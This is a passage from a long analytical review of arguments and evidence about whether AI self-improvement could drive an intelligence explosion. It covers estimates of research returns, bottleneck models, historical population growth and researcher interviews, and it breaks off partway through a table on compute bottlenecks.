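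Ord's argument has more effect on how to interpret the evidence. In the economic model, an r above one is enough to predict a singularity. But any measurement of r covers a limited range of A, while the existence of a singularity depends on what happens at every level above that range. Ord still counts high returns as evidence for an explosion, but weaker evidence than the economic model suggests. Measurements of AI ability are also noisy, and near the boundary a tiny difference in returns or generation times leads to a completely different long-run curve.

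He therefore recommends tracking the generation time separately. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for the later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A fall from three months to three weeks would be a warning even if the models were improving at their usual rate, because gains could then compound about four times as often.

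## The case that self-improvement gives steady or fading growth

Ord doubts that self-improvement can produce a singularity. Other sceptics go further and doubt that it can keep growth accelerating. They expect the power p in the feedback equation to be one or less, or to fall that low soon after AI takes over the research.

### Many small pieces of knowledge

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson began with a fictional company, UberTool. The company makes tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can undersell most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Groups of tools do sometimes improve one another quickly, but he argued that these bursts usually run out. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history have changed the growth rate of the world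 economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks the team fell short because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

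Hanson thinks that minds improve in the same way, and compares them to cities. One estimate put the land in and around New York at $28 trillion in 2006, and most of that value comes from how people have organised themselves there. Nobody expects a theorist to discover a deep theory of cities and suddenly design a far better city, because a city works by getting many details right. Hanson also cites Douglas Lenat, who concluded from EURISKO, the self-modifying program described earlier, that programs learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge entered by hand. If knowledge matters more than design, an AI gains little by editing its own design.

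Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change the brains of the people using them, whereas a self-rewriting AI changes the mind that does the inventing. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and have similar brain anatomy, but no amount of teaching will make one understand that Paris is the capital of France. A change in design can therefore open up knowledge that was out of reach. Hanson answered that people can describe almost anything new as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, so the dispute is over which description is more useful.

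Language models have since given each of them some support. The models depend on enormous amounts of knowledge, as Lenat expected, but they learned it from text using a general design, without anyone entering it by hand.

Hanson has the better evidence on how innovation happens. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points out that citations in every academic field are spread over many papers, and that most innovation consists of "lots of little things". Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute the gains in AI's algorithmic efficiency mainly to many small changes. Together, however, these changes have made algorithms about three times as efficient every year, and a company running a million AI researchers could produce thousands of small insights. Hanson's argument is therefore strong against a single program that improves itself in isolation, but much weaker against the economic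 model, where progress depends on total research labour.

### Exponential growth as the default

The computer scientist Ed Felten objects to faster-than-exponential growth in general. In a January 2018 blog post for Princeton CITP, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he says that he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity and that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. In his second CITP post, he treats such growth as ruled out and takes exponential growth as the obvious alternative.

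Felten's premises do not rule out faster-than-exponential growth. Solomonoff had already derived a singularity from two equations in 1985, and although one can reject his assumptions, they provide a theoretical basis for it. Felten also acknowledges in the first post that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, so an argument against infinite growth leaves double exponential growth possible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano challenged Felten's remaining premise, a generalisation about the past, in a comment noting that the human population's annual growth rate rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and 1%.

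Felten's second post makes a better argument, based on chess. The Elo ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Suppose that skill at designing AI also rises only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, A. Felten then writes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c \log A$$

and A grows only slightly faster than in a straight line. If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 166 years.

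This result depends on an assumption about what design skill achieves. In Felten's equation, a designer with a given level of skill adds a fixed *amount* of intelligence each year. If the same designer instead adds a fixed *percentage*, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A \log A$$

which is Ord's example of double exponential growth. With the same starting point and first doubling, ten doublings now take about three and a half years. The returns to intelligence in design skill are equally poor in both versions. Felten concludes only that chess casts doubt on Good's word "unquestionably", and he is right about that. To show that growth would be exponential or slower, he would also need evidence about what a designer of constant skill can achieve.

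In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) extends the argument beyond chess. He cites research finding that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. Some would now name the time horizon, although the problems of scale described earlier apply to it as well as to Elo ratings.

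### Harder ideas, slow steps and physical limits

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

One reason growth might stay steady or fade is that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it produced less than one. AI researchers may work faster, but they would still have to make the harder discoveries that remain.

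A single slow step can also hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the process is only ten times as fast. Physical limits and costs are further obstacles. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Rising difficulty slows progress only if it outpaces the growth of research labour, and difficulty rose slowly in Thorstad's own example, computer chips. He reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times over those years, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. In a closed loop, where each doubling also doubled the number of researchers, chip progress would have accelerated if the factories had kept up.

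*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, criticizes many objections for lacking numbers. This criticism applies to Thorstad's point about physical limits, since a limit that is still a millionfold away leaves room for a great deal of acceleration. The review takes regulation more seriously, arguing that it could prevent a tenfold rise in economic growth, though this would generally require lasting global coordination.

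### Who has to prove the case

Thorstad argues that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is an extraordinary claim with a low initial probability, so its defenders need very strong evidence. He does not claim that such an explosion is physically impossible.

Thorstad finds the evidence from philosophers weak. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a relatively small difference in design ability was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it gives little evidence about whether returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He also thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing intelligent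 systems, so the example does not connect intelligence with design ability. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad considers many of Bostrom's examples to be plausible stories of rapid improvement, with no evidence that it will happen.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, reply that the hypothesis has a weak version and a strong one, and that the weak version faces much less serious objections but is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also use data on machine learning to defend the strong version. Their model assumes that doubling the computing power available to AI researchers doubles the amount of research they do. A commenter on their forum post objected that each newly hired person brings new ideas and a different background, while copies of an AI are identical. One author answered that copies could retrain and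 develop new ideas, whereas a company hiring people has to accept less and less talented candidates. The commenter replied that a company staffed entirely by copies of one person would share that person's blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement. This is a dispute about lambda, which would be low if the copies kept making the same mistakes.

People also disagree about whether steady growth or explosive growth is the extraordinary claim. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* finds no good reason in economics to dismiss the possibility of explosive growth. Growth has mostly accelerated over the past ten thousand years, although steady growth looks normal to someone who considers only the last century.

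### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

The best-known example of faster-than-exponential growth is the human population. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years when they dated the infinity to 13 November 2026. On a simple hyperbola, the population multiplied by the number of years left is constant. The real figures came remarkably close to this for most of the twentieth century:

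| Year | Population (billions) | Years left | Population × years left (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.6 | 127 | about 200 |
| 1975 | 4 | 52 | about 210 |
| 1987 | 5 | 39 | about 200 |
| 1999 | 6 | 27 | about 160 |

In the 1970s and 1980s, the formula did better than many demographers' forecasts. IBTimes UK dates the start of the shortfall to about 1993.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, explains the long acceleration. A larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use the good ones. For most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer people, so the population's growth rate rose in proportion to its size, which is the feedback equation with p equal to two. Kremer tested the explanation on regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the larger regions, which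 had started with more people, had more advanced technology and denser populations. Eurasia and Africa came first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is evidence for the feedback loop itself, which a good fit to a curve cannot provide.

Population growth slowed because people began having fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had let more children survive, and that families became smaller once death rates had fallen, especially as contraception and city life spread. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The world's population was a little over eight billion on the day for which von Foerster's formula gave infinity, and the United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

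Von Foerster never expected an infinite population. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) describes the date his equation gave for one as the point where the equation stopped making physical sense, and the paper as a warning that societies could act on by changing how many children they had. Growth slowed without the population reaching a physical limit because better technology stopped leading to more people, which nobody in 1960 could have predicted from the curve.

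Thorstad concludes from this that even a long record of accelerating growth cannot justify projecting that acceleration over many more orders of magnitude. Christiano, considering the same history, agrees that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asks whether technology has already reached its limits or still leaves room for growth of 10% or 100% a year.

AI could restore the link between better technology and more researchers, which broke when birth rates fell. A company can turn better software into more researchers by running more copies of it, regardless of birth rates. But it still needs chips, money and legal permission, and a lack of any of these could slow AI research as falling birth rates slowed population growth. The history of population growth contradicts Felten's claim that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially, but it also gives good reason to distrust any singularity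 date obtained by fitting a curve.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits and elsewhere in industry.

Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but in 16 interviews the researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Participants mentioned computing power as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student doubted that the language models of the time could produce ideas that would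 change a field. Models have advanced a lot since then, and Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers, though changing the direction of AI research may require a different kind of idea.

Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while several academics saw major obstacles. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden take-off.

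Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, and one considered academics less well informed than many members of the public. Academics described a culture shaped by decades of broken promises about AI, where talk of an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crackpot. Some participants also pointed out that believers are more likely to join AI companies and those companies have investors to impress.

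The interviews cannot show how common each view is, because Field and colleagues deliberately looked for dissenters and did not randomly choose the 182 people they invited. They defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that leads to "exponential growth in AI capabilities", so a participant could expect an explosion without expecting faster-than-exponential growth.

### An S-shaped curve

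Genewein and colleagues take both possibilities seriously. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, then tenfold yearly growth in compute produces steady, linear progress. If ability instead rises in proportion to compute, the same growth in compute makes ability grow exponentially. Self-improvement could in principle make growth hyperbolic, but they agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. In finite natural systems, growth usually slows long before a singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. They think nobody knows when AI research will slow in this way, because its automation has only just begun.

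An S-curve can still contain a long period of faster-than-exponential growth. A simple way to add a ceiling K to the feedback equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

The growth rate falls from the start if p is one, but if p is two it rises until A reaches half the ceiling, when only one doubling remains. In that case, with a ceiling a thousand times the starting level, the growth rate peaks at about 250 times its initial value. If the obstacles build up gradually, as in the simulation by Davidson and Houlden, the peak comes much earlier and is far lower. How soon the obstacles start to slow growth therefore matters more than the eventual shape of the curve.

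Even if the best models stopped improving, AI could still change the economy a great deal. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software would keep cutting the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten.

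## Do the returns to research outrun rising difficulty?

People on both sides accept that AI research gets harder as it advances, but they disagree about whether the growth in AI labour can keep up. In the economic model, that depends on whether the returns to research, r, are above or below one.

### How researchers estimate r

Researchers estimate r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the research effort behind it. Suppose AI software becomes 16 times as efficient over six years while research effort grows eightfold. Efficiency has doubled four times and effort three times, so r is four thirds, or about 1.33. Now suppose the eightfold figure left out a large increase in computing power for experiments, and that effort grew 32-fold once this is included. Effort then doubled five times, and r is only 0.8.

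The method works only if both quantities have grown at steady rates for a while. After a sudden surge in effort, efficiency has not had time to respond, so the ratio comes out too low. This may already be happening. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this use out of their estimate because they think it is probably still a small share of spending, but no AI company publishes the figure.

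Research effort combines staff, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. This assumes that companies spend efficiently, moving money between salaries and chips until another dollar spent on either would help equally.

### Estimates from chips, software and AI companies

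The best-known historical study, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues (2020), covers industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The chip figures given earlier imply that r was roughly 5, since capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort had to grow about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. This did not lead to runaway growth because people, rather than the chips themselves, did the research.

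AI software has a shorter and patchier record. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report collects measurements of how long efficiency took to double:

| Field | What became more efficient | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Training | 16 months |
| Translation | Training | 4 to 6 months |
| Go | Training | 4 months |
| Dota, a video game | Training | 25 days |
| Atari games | Use of training data | 10 to 18 months |
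| Language models, 2012–2023 | Training | 8 months (95% range 5 to 14) |
| Language models, since late 2021 | Cost of running | 3.6 months |

The figures for translation, Go and Dota come from rougher analyses over shorter periods. Rates of improvement vary even more among algorithms outside AI. On very large problems, close to half of the algorithm families in one analysis hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average.

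In each field, r is above one if efficiency doubled faster than effort did. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. They based their range for r, about 1 to 4, on this comparison.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns to research for several kinds of software in 2024. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies imply that software progress would slow if research effort stayed constant. Acceleration would therefore have to come from the additional labour that better AI provides.

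In November 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI measured research effort in two ways. They first counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language modelling. The central estimate of r was above one in all three fields and highest for language models, but the ranges were wide and included values below one.

They then used data from OpenAI, where spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025. With two thirds of the weight on computing, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of language models tripled each year, which gives an r of about 0.96.

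Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, on the assumption that efficiency and effort both triple each year. But the published estimates of efficiency growth that they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Combining the efficiency estimates with two rates of growth in effort gives very different values of r:

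| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all software) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Chan and colleagues used a value of 1.39 in September 2026, which is well inside this spread. Li and colleagues note that Chan's group built on Ho and Whitfill's estimates and cites one estimate with a 90% interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09. The calibration therefore has the weaknesses that Ho and Whitfill themselves had pointed out in that data.

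### Weak data and a stretched model

Ho and Whitfill's main complaint about the data is that they count research effort within a single field or company, while ideas also come from outside it. Many language models use residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network, and this technique owes a lot to work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves that work out. Measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing budget likewise leaves out the academics whose ideas OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at AI companies. If so, including academic effort would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

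The data on efficiency are no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. They suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have changed that pace.

They also object to the model. Charles Jones designed it for a whole economy, in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested it under the conditions of an intelligence explosion, which would multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

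Their most damaging point is that all of these values of r come from years when computing for experiments grew quickly. If the number of chips stops growing and only labour increases, Ho and Whitfill's simplest model keeps only labour's share of r, about a third. The OpenAI figure falls from 0.96 to 0.32, and all their other central estimates are also below one. This result depends on the two-thirds weight for computing, which is partly a guess, and on how easily AI labour can make up for missing experiments, which past data do not show.

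### From statistics to experiments

Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers had learned most of what they could from existing data and should run experiments. One proposed experiment would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Another would test how much software progress comes from better training data. They also wanted to know whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They did not expect experiments to settle everything, partly because testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model.

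Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of individual algorithms directly instead of inferring it from published results, and found that many gains grow with the size of the training run. The 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold figures in the table above are theirs. If they are right, some apparent software progress depends on having more chips each year, and r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

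Nobody appears to have run the experiment with randomly assigned budgets. Cunningham and colleagues still list it as something AI companies could do, but note that it would be expensive. They suggest two cheaper alternatives: companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

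The closest look at research effort so far comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code. The contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. The AI model's estimates were lower, so METR scaled them up to match the contributors' recollections.

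After the first few months, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, and this hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If doubling the speed doesn't make the next improvement harder to find, beta is about zero and r has no upper limit.

METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Contestants mostly borrowed known techniques at first, so each 1% improvement cost only about $200 of labour, compared with about $2,500 later. Original ideas took roughly eight times as much work per 1% as borrowed ones, so counting effort without considering where ideas came from can leave out a lot. One contributor had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about the contest, time that is hard to assign to any one record.

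The same figures can even produce a low r. Over the later period, total spending on labour since the start of the contest rose from about $50,000 to $250,000, while training time fell by 57%. Effort doubled 2.3 times and speed doubled 1.2 times, so r would be about 0.5. But this count starts in May 2024 and leaves out the decades of earlier research that the contestants relied on. Including it would mean far fewer doublings of effort and a much higher r. An estimate of r can therefore depend more on when the count starts than on what happened during the contest.

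### The recursive reproduction number

An estimate of r describes a loop in which AI does all the research, which is not how AI companies work today. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev proposes a test for loops that still include people. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the average number of people that each infected person infects:

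$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here, a measures how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next generation of AI, and σ measures how quickly research gets harder.

Suppose a 1% improvement in AI could make research 2% more productive, but half of this gain is lost because people can't review all the results or there are too few chips to test them, so research becomes only 1% more productive. If the same improvement also makes further progress 0.8% harder, the reproduction number is 1/0.8, or 1.25, and small gains grow from one generation to the next. If two thirds of the productivity gain is lost instead, the reproduction number is about 0.83 and small gains fade.

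When nothing is lost and research labour rises in proportion to A, the reproduction number equals r. If half the gain is lost, Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39 gives a reproduction number of about 0.69. A company could therefore have returns well above one but no self-sustaining loop until it removed enough of the obstacles to turning an AI system's ideas into its successor.

The test describes the loop only at its present level. The fraction of gains that gets through may rise as AI takes over more work, while research gets harder as a method approaches its limits. The reproduction number can therefore rise above one for a time and then fall back below it, and a new kind of AI system could raise it again. In Burtsev's simulations, feedback too weak to sustain itself still shortened the time between two illustrative levels of AI from 72 years to 53. Strong feedback cut it to less than half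 a year.

Fast progress does not show that the reproduction number is above one. A larger research budget speeds up gains but also brings harder problems sooner, so the number stays the same in Burtsev's basic model. The pace of growth also depends on how long gains take to feed back into research. With a reproduction number of 1.39 and a six-month development cycle, a small extra gain could double at most about once a year, however large the budget.

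The reproduction number for a whole industry can also be higher than for any company in it. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each gets a further 0.3 from the other's advances, the number for the pair is 1.1. Data from a single company would leave this out, just as OpenAI's budget leaves out the contribution of academics.

Burtsev chose the inputs to his simulations for illustration, because nobody has measured them separately. Cunningham and colleagues come closest to a measurement with a related test. They calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying r by how much research effort rises as models improve, and by how much models improve as software becomes more efficient. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham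 and colleagues use engineers' reports of their own productivity to estimate a gain of about 9% per point, so the strength of the loop is roughly 0.6.

However, 9% would be enough if r were above about 1.7, and three of the values of r in the table above are higher than that. The 9% figure is also at least as uncertain as r. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors describe the calibration as very loose and as a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

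### Why a measured return cannot settle the long run

Ord's warning that returns measured over a limited range cannot establish a singularity applies even to a precise estimate of r. His example of growth without a singularity in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where A grows at a speed proportional to A log A, shows why. The power p at any level is

$$p = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln A}$$

This power is about 1.39 when A is 13, the same as in Chan and colleagues' calibration. It falls to 1.14 when A is a thousand and 1.07 when A is a million, but always stays above one. Measuring it at any single level of A would therefore correctly show that growth is accelerating. A curve whose power stayed at 1.39 would become vertical, but this one never does.

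A low estimate does not settle the long run either, since returns could rise if researchers discovered a better kind of AI system. Returns could also fall because of company decisions. Li and colleagues consider a company that moves a growing share of its AI labour from improving AI to other work, such as safety research. With r at 1.39, growth is exponential, with no singularity, if this share reaches 47% when software is ten times its starting level and 85% when it is a thousand times that level. Moving a constant share would only delay the singularity.

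### What an uncertain r does to dates

Li and colleagues also estimate how uncertainty about r affects the date of a singularity. They fit a bell curve for the logarithm of r to the interval of 0.73 to 2.09, and keep beta and the starting pace of progress from the calibration described earlier. On these assumptions, r has a 74% chance of being above one. If it is, the median wait for the singularity is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Including the cases where r is not above one, the chance of a singularity within five years is about 63%.

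Even if r is certain to be above one, the average wait is infinite, as mentioned earlier, because of the cases closest to one. The wait depends on how far r is above one:

$$\text{wait in months} \approx \frac{6.5}{\beta\,(r-1)}$$

At an r of 2 the wait is about six months, at 1.1 it is over five years, and at 1.01 it is more than fifty. Halving the distance from one doubles the wait. The cases close to one can be sorted into bands, each half as wide as the one before:

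| r | Chance, if r is above one | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 to 1.1 | about 7% | 5 to 11 years |
| 1.025 to 1.05 | about 3.5% | 11 to 21 years |
| 1.0125 to 1.025 | about 1.7% | 21 to 43 years |

Each band is about half as likely as the one before it, but its waits are twice as long, so every band adds roughly half a year to the average. There are infinitely many bands between 1 and 1.1, so the average is infinite.

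Whatever the exact shape of the bell curve, the average wait is infinite if values of r just above one are about as likely as slightly higher ones. It would become finite if better data ruled out a narrow band just above one. The median is much less sensitive to these cases, but it depends on beta, because halving beta while keeping r the same would double every wait. Li and colleagues chose their curve only to illustrate the mathematics and do not claim that it describes the real uncertainty about r.

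The longest waits are the least believable forecasts. If r is 1.01, the model assumes it stays almost exactly constant for half a century while software improves by an enormous factor on the same chips. A small fall in r at any point would prevent the singularity, and a small rise would bring it forward by decades.

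## Can every part of AI research speed up together?

Estimating r, however precisely, means treating AI research as a single kind of work. But research takes ideas, code, experiments, data and judgement, and extra code doesn't make up for a missing experiment. When the parts of a process complement one another like this, the slowest part limits the speed of the whole process.

### When most of the work becomes instant

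Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI can do 90 days of the work, such as coding and analysis, but people have to do the other ten. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days. At a hundred times their speed it takes 10.9 days, and if AI's part becomes instant it takes ten. The first tenfold gain saves 81 days, and all later gains together save nine. To finish the project in one day, even with AI's part instant, AI would have to take over nine of the ten days of work that people still do.

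The same arithmetic can produce the growth spurts mentioned earlier. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes whose computing costs add up. If each accounts for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls by 45%. Further work on that process can save at most another 5% of the original cost, so progress stalls until AI starts to improve the other one. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and least with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

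A shortage of good training data could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress consists of improvements in data. They also cite a study which found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, data would not become a bottleneck.

### More tasks and more AI labour

Tadepalli's model, mentioned earlier, does not assume that more copies of an AI can make up for a missing ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of work that each chip yields on those tasks. The numbers of chips and people are fixed, and the following formula gives research output, R:

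$$\frac{1}{R^{s}} = \frac{\alpha^{1/\sigma}}{X^{s}} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}}{L^{s}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad s = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

Here L is human labour, X is AI labour measured in equivalent human researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is zero, extra work can't make up for it at all, and if σ is below one, the tasks are complements. If there is too little AI labour to cover all the tasks AI can do, people help with those tasks and output is L + X.

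With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the formula gives these outputs, where people working alone produce 1:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | about 960 | about 134,000 |

Large gains in output require growth in both the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do. When AI can do half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times human labour raises output by only about a third. When AI labour is ten times human labour, going from 90% of tasks to 99% adds almost nothing, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

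For an explosion, both must also grow fast enough to outrun rising difficulty. Suppose a 1% rise in the level of AI technology makes AI labour η% more plentiful and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With lambda and beta as in the economic model, the two conditions are

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

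The efficiency returns, r_E, are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the ceiling in the table's last column doubles for the same increase in effort. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks left to people limit progress. The population of AI researchers grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of research if only capability improves fast enough.

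Tadepalli estimates both from recent data:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Above one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% of simulated cases |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% of simulated cases |

The efficiency estimate compares a yearly gain in efficiency of about 2.5-fold with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold. The gain is a weighted average of four measurements that differ widely. The highest, 3.2-fold a year, comes from the falling cost of running open models. The lowest, about 9% a year, includes only improvements that help small and large models equally. The comparison leaves out computing for experiments, which has grown faster than staff. Counting it as a research input would lower the efficiency returns to about 0.8.

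For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. On that estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Software progress alone would then cut the human-only share by more than two thirds a year, for example from 30% to about 9%.

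That 60% comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If Tadepalli's method includes all tasks longer than one hour, the figure is about 30%, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. If we also assume that no task can make up for another, they fall to about 0.5. The central estimate of 3.45 is well above one, but it depends heavily on these assumptions.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the choice of ranges. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of cases. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared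 with 24% for knowing everything else.

In this model, people always do some share of the tasks, so it doesn't describe fully automated research. It treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

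### Can researchers replace experiments?

With more labour, a company can design its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. But at some point it has to test its ideas, and that takes chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing. The answer is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between research labour and computing for experiments. If AI labour grows while the number of chips stays fixed, an explosion requires the following:

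| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above one | Lambda is greater than beta, as in the economic model |
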